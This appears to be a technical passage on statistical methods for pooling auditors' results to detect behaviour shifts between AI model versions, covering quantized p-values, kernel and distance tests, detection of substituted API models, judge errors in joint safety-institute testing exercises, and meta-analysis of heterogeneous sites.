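*Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) works out how much power the centre loses when sites round their p-values. Each of m sites calculates a p-value for each of d behaviours and sends the centre one of D possible values in its place. A verdict has D = 2, and b bits allow $D = 2^b$. The p-values are independent. They are uniform if the behaviour has not changed, and otherwise follow a known distribution that favours small values. The centre must keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, and power is the expected share of behaviours it detects when all d have shifted.

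The benchmark is the most powerful test for someone who sees every p-value in full. If the centre can recover the p-values from the reports, it can run that test and lose no power. Any loss relative to this benchmark therefore comes from rounding the p-values, not from keeping the data at the sites.

Their main example has two sites. When a behaviour has shifted, a p-value of u has density 2(1 − u), so values near zero are twice as common as they would be with no shift. This is a weak signal, which a lone site would detect only about 10% of the time. For one behaviour the best test reports a shift when

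$$(1-u_1)(1-u_2) > 0.70.$$

The boundary of this region is a curve, because stronger evidence at one site can make up for weaker evidence at the other. P-values of 0.01 and 0.28 are enough to report a shift, but 0.22 and 0.22 are not. If each site sends one bit, the best plan is to send whether its p-value is below 0.224 and to report a shift when both are. This replaces the curved region with a square, so the centre misses the first pair and reports a shift for the second. If each site can send more than two levels, the centre can approximate the curve with smaller rectangles, but no finite number of levels reproduces it exactly.

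With several behaviours, the centre also has to decide how many to report. For two behaviours, the regions for reporting none, one or both meet at corners, which one-bit reports from auditors approximate even less well. The next table gives the loss from one-bit reports when the thresholds are well chosen.

| Sites | Behaviours | Power with full p-values | Share of that power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
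| 2 | 1 | 0.160 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.156 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 8 | at least 0.135 | at least 11.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.360 | 10.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.542 | 18.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.643 | 18.4% |

Dubey and Huo could not calculate the benchmark for eight behaviours, so they compared one-bit with two-bit reports. For one behaviour, the loss eventually falls to zero as more sites join, because every reasonable method then detects the shift.

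The loss shrinks quickly as reports become finer. Dubey and Huo proved that for smooth distributions like the one above, and at least two sites, the smallest possible loss lies between two constant multiples of 1/D². Each extra bit doubles D, so it divides the loss by about four once reports are fine enough. Rounding matters only in cells that the boundary crosses, where the centre cannot tell which side the true p-values are on. With equal-width cells, these have a total probability of order 1/D, and the strength of the evidence within each varies by order 1/D, so the loss is of order 1/D². Better-placed cells can reduce the constant but not change the exponent. For two sites and two behaviours, equal-width reports of one, two and three bits (two, four and eight levels) lose 28%, 2.9% and 0.8% of the benchmark's power.

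But auditors shouldn't count on 99.2%. Z-scores from large samples are approximately normal, and the theorem doesn't cover normal shifts because very small p-values can then be arbitrarily strong evidence. When Dubey and Huo simulated one behaviour with a normal shift of two standard errors at two sites, the best one-bit report lost 9.7% of the power instead of 1.1%. In another example with three sites and two behaviours, three-bit reports reached 0.797, about 94% of the 0.852 benchmark. With eight equal cells, p-values of 0.001 and 0.12 fall in the same cell and are reported identically. Sites could use narrower cells near zero or send p-values to three significant digits.

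### How the centre reads the reports

Combining p-values with a poor formula can lose more power than having each site report only one bit. In an example with two sites and one behaviour, Fisher's method has power of 0.131 with the full p-values, while one well-chosen bit per site gives 0.158. Fisher's method ranks results by the product of the p-values, but the best test here ranks them by the product of one minus each p-value.

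The difference grows with the number of behaviours. For eight behaviours and two sites, the best test that applies Bonferroni's correction to the full p-values has a power of 0.023. The best joint rule for one-bit reports has a power of 0.120, despite using far less information. Under the joint rule, weaker evidence for each behaviour can be enough when several appear to have changed, whereas Bonferroni's correction tests each behaviour without using the results for the others.

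These gains assume that all the behaviours shifted. For eight behaviours, the joint reading's advantage over separate tests on one-bit reports shrinks from 419% to 157% if the centre averages power equally over every possible number of shifted behaviours. The joint rule also requires the distribution of p-values after a shift, which auditors rarely know. It assumes that the behaviours are independent, but scores from the same transcripts are usually correlated. In Dubey and Huo's three-site simulations, correlation raised the joint rule's family-wise error rate from 5% to between 6.4% and 6.7%.

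The safer default combines the sites' results for each behaviour using Fisher's statistic, then applies Bonferroni's correction across behaviours. The centre replaces each report with the largest p-value it could represent, then compares the statistic with its exact distribution for rounded p-values rather than the usual chi-squared table. This controls false alarms even if the behaviours are correlated, but the sites must still be independent.

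### Counting reports or requiring agreement

A regulator might want to act only after every auditor has confirmed a shift. Dubey and Huo tested what is lost under such a rule by reanalysing two collections of real results as if each site had sent only a coarse report.

The first came from a 2022 benchmark of AI models that outline brain tumours in scans. The scans stayed at the institutions that owned them, and the models were sent there. Dubey and Huo used 2,178 cases from 25 institutions and compared one model with four others on three parts of the tumour, for 12 comparisons in total. At each institution, the p-value came from a test of whether the chosen model beat the other model on more than half of the cases.

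The second was Many Labs 1, in which 36 groups of participants repeated well-known psychology experiments. Its 16 tests and their predicted directions were fixed in advance. One group lacked some results, so Dubey and Huo used 35. The table shows how many findings survived under the safer default rule with each report.

| What each site sends | Sites that must report it | Tumour comparisons, of 12 | Many Labs tests, of 16 |
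|---|---|---|---|
| Whether p is below about 0.8 | All | 5 | 11 |
| Whether p is at most 0.025 | 5 of 35 | not tested | 13 |
| Whether p is below 0.5 | 20 of 25, or 26 of 35 | 8 | 14 |
| Which quarter contains p | No fixed number | 10 | 14 |
| Which eighth contains p | No fixed number | 11 | 14 |
| The full p-value | No fixed number | 12 | 14 |

The rules in the first and third rows use one bit per site. Requiring agreement finds fewer effects because one unlucky site can block a finding. To use the whole false-alarm allowance, the centre has to set a very lenient p-value threshold, about 0.80 for the tumour data and 0.85 for Many Labs. Even then, a site with no effect will have a p-value above 0.80 about one time in five. If five of 25 auditors tested only behaviours that an update left unchanged, there would be a two-in-three chance that at least one of those five blocked the finding.

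Many Labs, for example, tested whether imagining a meeting with members of another group makes people more willing to meet them, and the effect was small. Only four of the 35 samples had a significant result, and the centre needed five to count the effect as detected. The count of directions did detect it, because 26 samples had effects in the predicted direction, exactly the number required. Four other samples had p-values above 0.85, and any one of them would have blocked agreement. Without two online samples whose participants may overlap with those in other samples, the count of directions also misses the effect, and only full p-values or reports with at least 32 levels detect it.

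Nobody knows the true answers in either dataset, so the extra findings may not be correct. However, each rule has the same nominal family-wise error rate of 5%, and the ordering stayed the same when Dubey and Huo tried other sets of comparisons. They chose the 12 tumour comparisons after the results were public, so the psychology data are the cleaner test. In both datasets, a finding means only that the effect exists at at least one site.

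Their theory indicates that requiring agreement becomes a greater disadvantage as the number of sites grows. For one behaviour and a family of distributions that includes the one above, the chance of missing a real shift falls exponentially as sites join if the centre counts reports, but only polynomially if it requires agreement. Suppose the auditors in the five-site audit test only for a rise, so that the pooled counts have power of 0.98. If each site reports whether its p-value is below 0.19 and the centre requires three such reports, power is 0.93. If all five must agree, the best threshold is 0.55 and power is 0.83. A regulator who wants evidence that a shift is widespread can ask at how many sites it appears, but that requires a separate test and more data.

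### What a p-value has already discarded

Dubey and Huo measure losses against the best test that uses the sites' p-values, and they state that this benchmark does not pool the underlying data. A report can therefore match the benchmark and still lose a great deal compared with the full transcripts.

Suppose each of the ten sites with 20 scores sends the p-value for its squared length, to whatever precision the centre wants. The p-value contains the same information as the length, and both omit the direction of the shift and the products between sites. Power is therefore again 25.5%, compared with 77.5% for the centralised test. If the sites rounded their p-values and kept 99% of that 25.5%, they would still have only about a third of the centralised test's power.

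No reasonable formula for combining the p-values can remove this loss. Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies*, considered sites that each send one number of any kind, including p-values and e-values. They required only that a small change in the numbers cannot cause a large change in the combined statistic. This excludes tricks such as hiding a whole vector in the digits of one number, but it allows the standard methods. Up to a constant, the squared detection threshold is then at least

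$$\frac{\sqrt d}{n}\,\min\!\left(\sqrt m,\ \frac{d}{\log m}\right).$$

With m sites and d behaviours, the penalty relative to the centralised test is again a factor of √m, unless the number of sites exceeds roughly d², or 400 for 20 behaviours. Above that threshold, the other term is smaller and determines the penalty. Vuursteen and colleagues then recommend dividing the behaviours among the sites and having each site send a signed result for one behaviour.

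A small group of auditors can instead send a signed p-value for every behaviour. The centre converts these to z-scores, which together give each site's whole standardised vector. It can then add the vectors before squaring and regain the 77.5%.

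## Which shifts does an agreed summary miss?

Auditors who send a signed result for every agreed score can match the centralised test on those scores. But some changes in behaviour leave the average of every agreed score unchanged, and adding auditors or prompts doesn't help to detect them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) makes this point about pass/fail scores, where two models can pass equally often even though their outputs differ.

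Such changes always exist. Most of the reports described so far are lists of means, since a failure rate is the mean of a pass/fail score. Suppose a response can take K different forms and the auditors report the means of d scores. The K probabilities must add up to 1, so they can change in K − 1 independent directions, and the d means respond to at most d of them. That leaves at least K − 1 − d directions in which behaviour can change without changing any mean. For language models, K is enormous. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words), a 50-token response can take about 10²⁵⁵ forms.

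### Changes that cancel out

Suppose an update makes a model worse at refusing cyberattack requests and better at giving medical advice. The auditors run 1,000 prompts per version in each domain and see exactly the expected number of failures.

| Domain | Baseline failures | Current failures | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 20 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Medical advice | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | −4.6 |
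| Both | 80 of 2,000 | 80 of 2,000 | 0 |

The overall failure rate stays at 4%, so a test on the totals gives a positive result only about 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate, even with a million prompts. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does no better even if it treats the domains separately, because it adds their changes and the increases and decreases cancel. The centre should add the counts across sites within each domain, square each domain's z, and add the squares. The sum is about 42, far above the threshold of 5.99 for two domains.

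Counts by site can miss shifts that counts by domain would show. If ten sites each run a tenth of the prompts in both domains, a typical site records 2 + 6 = 8 failures from the baseline version and 6 + 2 = 8 from the current one. However, finer categories make an equal rise in failures everywhere harder to detect. A test with 80% power on the totals has only about 31% power against such a rise when the centre adds squared changes over 20 categories.

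A mean can also hide a change at the extremes. Suppose the baseline version's toxicity scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and never exceed 0.5. After an update, 1% of answers score 0.90 and the rest average about 0.092, so the mean is still 0.10. With 1,000 prompts per version, about ten answers score above 0.5 after the update and none before it, a difference with a p-value of 0.002. The standard deviation also rises to about 0.095, but the centre won't see that rise if each site sends only one standard error for the difference between versions.

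### Histograms

A histogram would reveal the toxic answers. Each site divides the scale into, say, ten bands and counts each version's answers in each band. The centre adds the counts across sites and compares the versions with a chi-squared test. A centralised test on the banded scores would use the same totals.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, showed how much a few histograms can detect. They tested whether companies that resell access to language models secretly substitute cheaper ones, using five prompts that each ask the model to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so the auditor counts the choices from 50 answers to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model.

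Each prompt gives a p-value, and Miao and colleagues combine the five by averaging tan[π(½ − p)]. This quantity is huge when p is tiny, so one prompt that reveals a difference is enough for the test to detect it. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including successive versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For the four models whose results they report in detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. The test uses only counts, so several auditors who ran the same five prompts could add up their counts without losing any information it needs. But a change in the model's favourite colours doesn't show whether it has become more dangerous, and the test could miss a dangerous change that doesn't affect them.

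Separate histograms also miss changes in how scores combine. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and sounds confident 50% of the time. In the baseline version the two are unrelated, so 5% of answers are both wrong and confident. In the current version every wrong answer sounds confident, which doubles that share to 10%, although neither overall rate has changed. A joint table of both scores would show the change with a z of 4.2 for 1,000 prompts per version. But a joint table of ten scores with ten bands each would have ten billion cells.

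### Kernel tests from random features

Kernel tests check for changes in many combinations of features without tabulating each one. When the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on infinitely many features, auditors can use random features to compute a finite approximation to send.

Suppose every site uses the same embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers x so that similar texts get similar lists. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two embeddings, such as the Gaussian kernel, a theorem by Salomon Bochner gives

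$$k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos(\omega\cdot x)\cos(\omega\cdot y) + \sin(\omega\cdot x)\sin(\omega\cdot y)\big],$$

where ω is a random vector, called a frequency, whose distribution depends on the kernel. Each term is a product of something calculated from x alone and something calculated from y alone, so nobody has to hold both texts. The procedure is as follows:

1. The sites use a common seed to draw the same R frequencies.
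2. For every transcript, each site calculates R cosines and R sines.
3. Each site averages these 2R numbers over its baseline transcripts and over its current ones, then sends the difference between the two averages and its number of prompts.
4. The centre takes a weighted average of the sites' difference vectors, squares the entries, adds them up and divides by R.

The result approximates the MMD² of the pooled transcripts. The centre adds vectors before squaring, so it keeps the between-site comparisons that block tests discard.

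The centre also needs a threshold, but it cannot shuffle transcripts it doesn't hold. Instead, each site can randomly swap the version labels on its own transcripts, prompt by prompt, and recalculate its difference vector. If each site does this 199 times, the centre can combine the sites' first shuffled vectors, then their second, and so on, to see how large the statistic would be by chance. With 1,000 frequencies, each site sends about 400,000 numbers in total.

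*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) shows that if the approximation uses a fixed number R of frequencies, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects barely more often than its false-alarm rate, however large the samples. This is because two different distributions can agree over a range of frequencies, and if all R frequencies fall in that range, the test can't tell the distributions apart. But if R grows with the sample size, however slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference, provided that the kernel can distinguish all distributions.

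If the size of a shift is measured by the MMD itself, the detection threshold shrinks as fast as the full kernel test's when the number of frequencies, R, equals the number of prompts per version, n. For smooth distributions and a different measure of size, R of order $n^{2d/(4s+d)}$ is enough, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and s describes the smoothness. This is smaller than n when s is greater than d/4. If the two distributions are normal and differ only in their means, a fixed number of frequencies is enough.

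Choi and Kim ran simulations with 1,000 observations per version, none of them from language models. 200 frequencies were enough to match the full test on one-dimensional normal data, slightly uneven distributions and images of handwritten digits, but high-dimensional normal data needed 1,000 frequencies.

Auditors can also choose features for their power to detect shifts instead of drawing them at random. *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels* (Song and Chen, 2021) describes a method that uses part of the data to find the most revealing points of comparison, which leaves less data for the test.

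Even the exact kernel test can miss some shifts in practice. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) describes earlier work finding that, when data has far more dimensions than observations, MMD tests respond mainly to changes in the means and the total variance. They can miss a change in how the dimensions relate to each other, such as the link between an answer being wrong and being confident. The test also cannot detect anything that the embedding leaves out.

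### Distances calculated at each site

Chen and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Distributed Two-Sample Testing*, avoid choosing features. Each site computes the Wasserstein distance between its baseline and current samples. The square of this distance is the smallest average squared distance the baseline points would have to move to match the current ones. The site then shuffles the version labels and recomputes the distance, 100 times in their experiments, and sends the original and shuffled results to the centre. The centre averages the sites' squared distances. To set the threshold, it picks one shuffled result at random from each site, averages those, and repeats this 1,000 times.

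The true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and Chen and Lin prove that power approaches 100% as each site's sample grows. With large enough samples, the test can therefore detect any difference in the data the sites compare. But a distance doesn't show the direction of a shift, so pooling distances causes the same loss as squaring before pooling.

In simulations with 250 observations per version at each site, false-alarm rates were between 3% and 9%, close to the intended 5%. For many of the simulated shifts, one site alone had nearly 100% power, so pooling could add little. A change in the spread of lopsided two-dimensional data was harder to detect, with power of 54.5% for one site, 78.5% for five and 74.5% for ten. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the dip at ten sites could be chance.

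Chen and Lin also gave each of ten sites images of a single handwritten digit, then replaced some of the images in the second sample with random digits.

| Share replaced | Power at single sites | Power of the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5% to 95.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.5% to 94.5% | 63.5% |

With 10% replaced, the joint test did better than the separate tests at nine of the sites but much worse than the one at the site with the 1s. Other digits probably stand out among 1s, and the joint test diluted that strong evidence by giving all ten sites equal weight. Chen and Lin didn't test all the images in one place, so their results don't show how much power the sites lost by keeping the data apart.

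### Tests on language-model outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied kernel tests to language models to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve them unaltered. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and responses of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised versions, which are stored at lower numerical precision to save money, and versions that watermark their text. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services failed the test.

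Pass rates on a coding benchmark can miss large differences between two versions of a model. In some of the pairs Gao and colleagues compared, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, yet their outputs were very different. In one pair, a commercial service's version of a Llama model wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit quantised version of the same model produced nonsense with long runs of exclamation marks. Training a model on one kind of text can also change its outputs on another. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 coding examples, the test detected the difference on Wikipedia prompts more than half the time.

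This test is easy to divide among auditors because its kernel only compares responses to the same prompt, which makes the statistic an average over prompts. If each prompt belongs to only one site, the centre can average the sites' statistics and get exactly the centralised result. This avoids the usual loss from squaring locally, because even the centralised test doesn't compare responses across prompts. A test that did could be more powerful against a shift that affects many prompts in the same way.

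Later tests use much smaller summaries. In *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the auditor gives a model 20 kinds of task, such as scheduling a meeting. Each task comes with several equivalent tools, and the auditor counts how often the model picks each one. The squared distance between two vectors of tool shares is exactly an MMD². With 50 responses per task, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself.

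That test benefits from ignoring the wording of answers. Companies that host a model often add their own instructions to each request, which changes the wording of the model's answers but rarely its choice of tools. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions to an unchanged model, their test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. But auditors of behaviour may want to detect changes caused by new instructions, so they have to decide which changes matter before they can judge whether a summary is flawed for missing some of them.

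The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of summary. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) record only the first token of each answer, with randomness set to the minimum. On most prompts the model then always gives the same token, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny change can shift the output towards one of them.

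With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test had an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best other text-only method at the same cost. (The AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services within 23 days. It responds to almost any change, harmless or not, so auditors could use it to decide when to run a full evaluation.

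Some changes are hard to find even in full responses. Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantised versions, using 10,000 responses from each version (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. On smaller models, the test by Gao and colleagues detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. A change this subtle may not matter for safety.

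### Questions that come later

Anyone who holds the transcripts can ask questions that nobody thought of when the auditors agreed on their scores. They can rescore old answers with a better judge, or read them and notice something new. In an experiment in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model read outputs from a Qwen model before and after training that made it give harmful advice. It detected the harmful advice, and also found that answers had become much shorter and contained factual errors. Reading can still miss shifts, though, and neither method in the experiment detected that a modified Gemma model responded as if its users were women.

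Auditors who keep their transcripts private can still answer later questions. The centre sends each site a new scoring rule or judge, and the site runs it on its stored transcripts and sends back new counts or means. For any statistic that adds up over transcripts, the centre gets the same answer as if it held all the transcripts. In the two-domain example, the centre could ask for counts by domain after seeing that the totals had not moved.

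This takes another round of work at every site and perhaps new permissions. Every site must also have saved its transcripts from both versions, because the baseline version may no longer be available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in 29 of 189 commercial services monitored hourly over four months.

A harder problem is that an agreed summary covers only what someone thought to measure. Suppose an update introduces a strange behaviour in one answer in 1,000, and a reader needs three examples to recognise the pattern. Ten auditors with 400 answers each would have four examples between them on average. Someone who read all 4,000 answers would have a 76% chance of seeing at least three. If each auditor reads only their own 400, the chance that any of them sees at least three is about 8%. Auditors could improve their chances without sharing the answers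 themselves by sharing descriptions of the odd ones.

Each new question also adds another chance of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction solves this if the centre fixes the number of questions in advance. The change in cyberattack failures stays significant after a correction for 1,000 questions, but a result with a p-value of 0.01 stays significant after a correction for at most five.

If a question came from reading the transcripts, testing it on the same transcripts is misleading, because the reader chose it for a pattern that looked unusual there. Someone with all the transcripts would have the same problem, so it doesn't come from keeping them separate. Because the auditors are already separate, five of the ten can search for possible changes and the other five can test them. This halves the sample used for testing, and a two-sided test with 80% power on all ten sites' data has about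 51% power on half of it.

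## What happens when auditors do not run the same test?

Most of the calculations so far assume that all sites measure behaviour in the same way, so that their results differ only by chance, but real auditors choose their own prompts, software and graders. The closest real examples are three joint exercises in which government AI institutes tested the same models. The institutes were studying how to test together, and none compared two versions of a model or tested for a behaviour shift. But the exercises show how much results can differ when only the set-up changes.

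### Three joint exercises

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first exercise, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. (The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.) All three institutes used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, yet the US team measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singapore team 89.9%. The UK team measured 94.8%.

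The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and their scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. The highest score came from the US team, which had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompts.

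*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes helped translate prompts and judged answers in languages they knew. Only Japan and Australia also ran their own tests. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were generally a little less safe than English ones.

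The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. In the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore again ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes for annotation. In the half on cybersecurity, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran tests on two open models. They first used a common configuration to check that their set-ups agreed, then each varied different settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools significantly affected success. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced the success of one model but not the other. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) still stresses that small changes in evaluation design can significantly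 affect results.

### Which differences cancel

An auditor who tests both versions with the same set-up can remove many of these differences by subtraction. Let k be 0 for the baseline version and 1 for the current one, and write the average score of version k at site j as

$$a_j + h_k + g_{jk}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the effect of the site's set-up on both versions, $h_k$ is the general behaviour of the version, and $g_{jk}$ is anything specific to that version at that site. The shift that site j measures is

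$$\delta_j = (h_1 - h_0) + (g_{j1} - g_{j0}).$$

The term $a_j$ cancels out, so if Singapore's software had lowered the scores of two versions by the same 6.3 points, the comparison between them would not have changed.

The last bracket is a site-by-version interaction, and it doesn't cancel. A limit on answer length, for example, rarely affects two versions equally. If an update makes a model reason at greater length, more of its answers will reach the limit and count as wrong, even if the model is no worse at the task. In the cybersecurity tests, one model had used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks, and the other in 19%. A larger allowance hardly helped, so the limit was not the main reason for these failures. Signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

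Temperature can create an interaction too. On the easier set, the sensitive model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. If two versions of a model differed in this sensitivity, sites using low and high temperatures would measure different shifts, and each measurement could be correct for the temperature used.

How the instructions are worded might matter in the same way. On the easier set, the stronger model led by 11.0 percentage points with the standard instructions, 6.4 with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 12.0 with a worked example. This variation may be due to chance, since Seah and colleagues found no significant effect of the instructions overall.

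### Judges that miss failures

In the multilingual exercise, the language model judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin and less than 9% in each of the other seven languages. Agents were harder to judge. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of transcripts, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

The two exercises used different models and tasks, so these ranges aren't strictly comparable. Annotators in the multilingual exercise could also see the judge's verdict, which may have increased agreement, whereas the agentic exercise kept the verdicts in a separate file. Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

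The direction of the errors matters more for an audit than their number. On 400 Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, people rejected 81 answers from one model and 30 from the other. The judge accepted 40 of those 81 and 19 of those 30, and it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. The first model's failure rate was therefore 20.3% according to people and 10.3% according to the judge.

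Suppose a judge catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is $f + (c-f)p$, and the measured shift is

$$(c - f)(p_1 - p_0).$$

A judge whose error rates stay constant causes no false alarms when behaviour hasn't changed, but it makes real shifts look smaller. In the earlier five-site example, where the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, a judge that catches only half the failures would reduce the power of the pooled test from 0.96 to 0.74.

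Errors that differ between model versions are more dangerous. The judge in the multilingual exercise most often erred when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. If an update made a model add more warnings, the measured failure rate could fall even though the answers were as harmful as before. Pooling would not correct this error if all sites used similar judges.

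Replacing the grader between rounds has the same effect. In the Japanese example, if a site had used human labels for the baseline version and the judge for the current version, an unchanged model would appear to have halved its failure rate. With 400 prompts per version, this false shift is about four standard errors. The site would have to rescore its stored baseline transcripts with the new judge before comparing the versions.

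Checking a judge against human annotators takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. A site needs about 90 confirmed failures from each version to detect, with 80% power, that the share of failures a judge catches has fallen from 50% to 30%. At a failure rate of 2%, annotators would have to read about 4,500 answers per version to find that many.

### Testing whether the sites agree

The centre can check for interactions with Cochran's Q, the standard test of heterogeneity. It measures how far the sites' estimates are from their weighted average:

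$$Q = \sum_j \frac{(\hat\delta_j - \hat\delta)^2}{s_j^2}.$$

If the true shift is the same at all m sites, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The same calculation works for the GSM8K scores, although they are accuracies rather than shifts. The UK and US teams gave standard errors of about 0.6 and 0.5 points, and the test's 1,319 questions imply one of about 0.8 for Singapore's first score. With that score, Q is about 45, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for three sites. With Singapore's corrected score, Q is 4.7, below the threshold. The scores and standard errors were enough to show that something was wrong, but the teams needed the code and transcripts to find out what.

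A fixed-effect model treats the true shift as the same number δ at every site. In a random-effects model, each site has its own true shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean δ and variance τ². The site's estimate then has variance $s_j^2 + \tau^2$, and the centre weights it by the inverse of that sum. *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate τ². With $w_j = 1/s_j^2$, the expected value of Q is

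$$(m-1) + \tau^2\left(\sum_j w_j - \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\sum_j w_j}\right),$$

so the centre sets this equal to the observed Q and solves for τ², using 0 if the answer is negative. For the GSM8K scores, the estimated τ falls from 2.9 percentage points before the correction to 0.6 after it.

The fixed-effect and random-effects models estimate different quantities. *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta-analysis* illustrates this with six trials of zinc lozenges, which shortened colds by an average of 2.04 days. The trials' results clearly differed, so 2.04 can't be an effect common to all six, but it is still a valid weighted average of their separate effects. In an audit, the fixed-effect average likewise describes the shift on the prompts these sites ran, even if the sites differ. A random-effects analysis is appropriate when the centre wants to generalise to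 other sites that might have taken part.

With few auditors, both the Q test and the estimate of variation between auditors are unreliable. If true shifts vary between auditors as much as sampling error does, Q detects this about half the time with ten auditors and 22% of the time with three. *Fully Bayesian hierarchical modelling in two stages, with application to meta-analysis* points out that analysts usually treat the estimated variation as if it were exact. When the variation is much larger than the standard errors, this raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 12% with five equally precise auditors. Using a t distribution with four degrees of freedom restores the 5% rate by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors.

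*Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) adds that the usual method assumes large samples in every study, which discourages analysts from including small ones. Analysts pooling audit results could likewise leave out auditors who observed few failures.

Pooling raw data instead of summaries does not solve these problems. In *On random-effects meta-analysis* (2015), Zeng and Lin showed that the usual summary method is at least as efficient in large samples as a joint maximum-likelihood analysis of the raw data. Unlike Zeng and Lin, Chen and colleagues assumed that the variation between sites stays constant as the samples grow. Their summaries matched raw data only in large samples, and their result also requires normally distributed shifts and maximum-likelihood estimates from each site. For survival data, *Evidence synthesis with reconstructed survival data*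 (2022) similarly finds that summaries reach full efficiency if sample sizes grow faster than the number of studies.

### When only one site sees the shift

Averaging dilutes a shift at one site, as in the earlier five-site example. Suppose ten equally precise sites test a model and only one finds a shift, which is four times its standard error. That is roughly a rise in failures from 2% to 8% with 400 prompts per version. In the pooled result, the shift is only 4/√10, or 1.26, times the pooled standard error.

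The centre can instead test the largest change at any site. With ten independent sites, it keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a change of at least 2.80 standard errors, in either direction, at one or more sites. It could also sum the squared z-scores from all the sites. The next table compares the power of these tests when the same total signal, measured by the sum of squares, is spread over different numbers of sites.

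| Sites with a shift, of ten | Shift at each, in standard errors | Power of the average | Power of the sum of squares | Power of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The maximum works best when only one site sees the shift, and the average works best when all sites see a shift in the same direction. The sum of squares has the same power in every row because, for equally precise sites, it equals the squared pooled z-score plus Q. When only one site sees the shift, most of the signal is in Q. A centre with each site's estimate and standard error can calculate all three statistics, but must correct for running several tests.

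A random-effects test would be a poor choice here. A large shift at one site raises the average, but it also raises the estimated variation between sites, which makes the average less certain. If the sites are equally precise, the random-effects z-score approaches 1 as that shift grows, so even a very large shift at one site would not reach the usual threshold of 1.96. *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects* (2013), from genetics, cites Han and Eskin's finding that the traditional random-effects test is conservative and rarely more powerful than the fixed-effect test.

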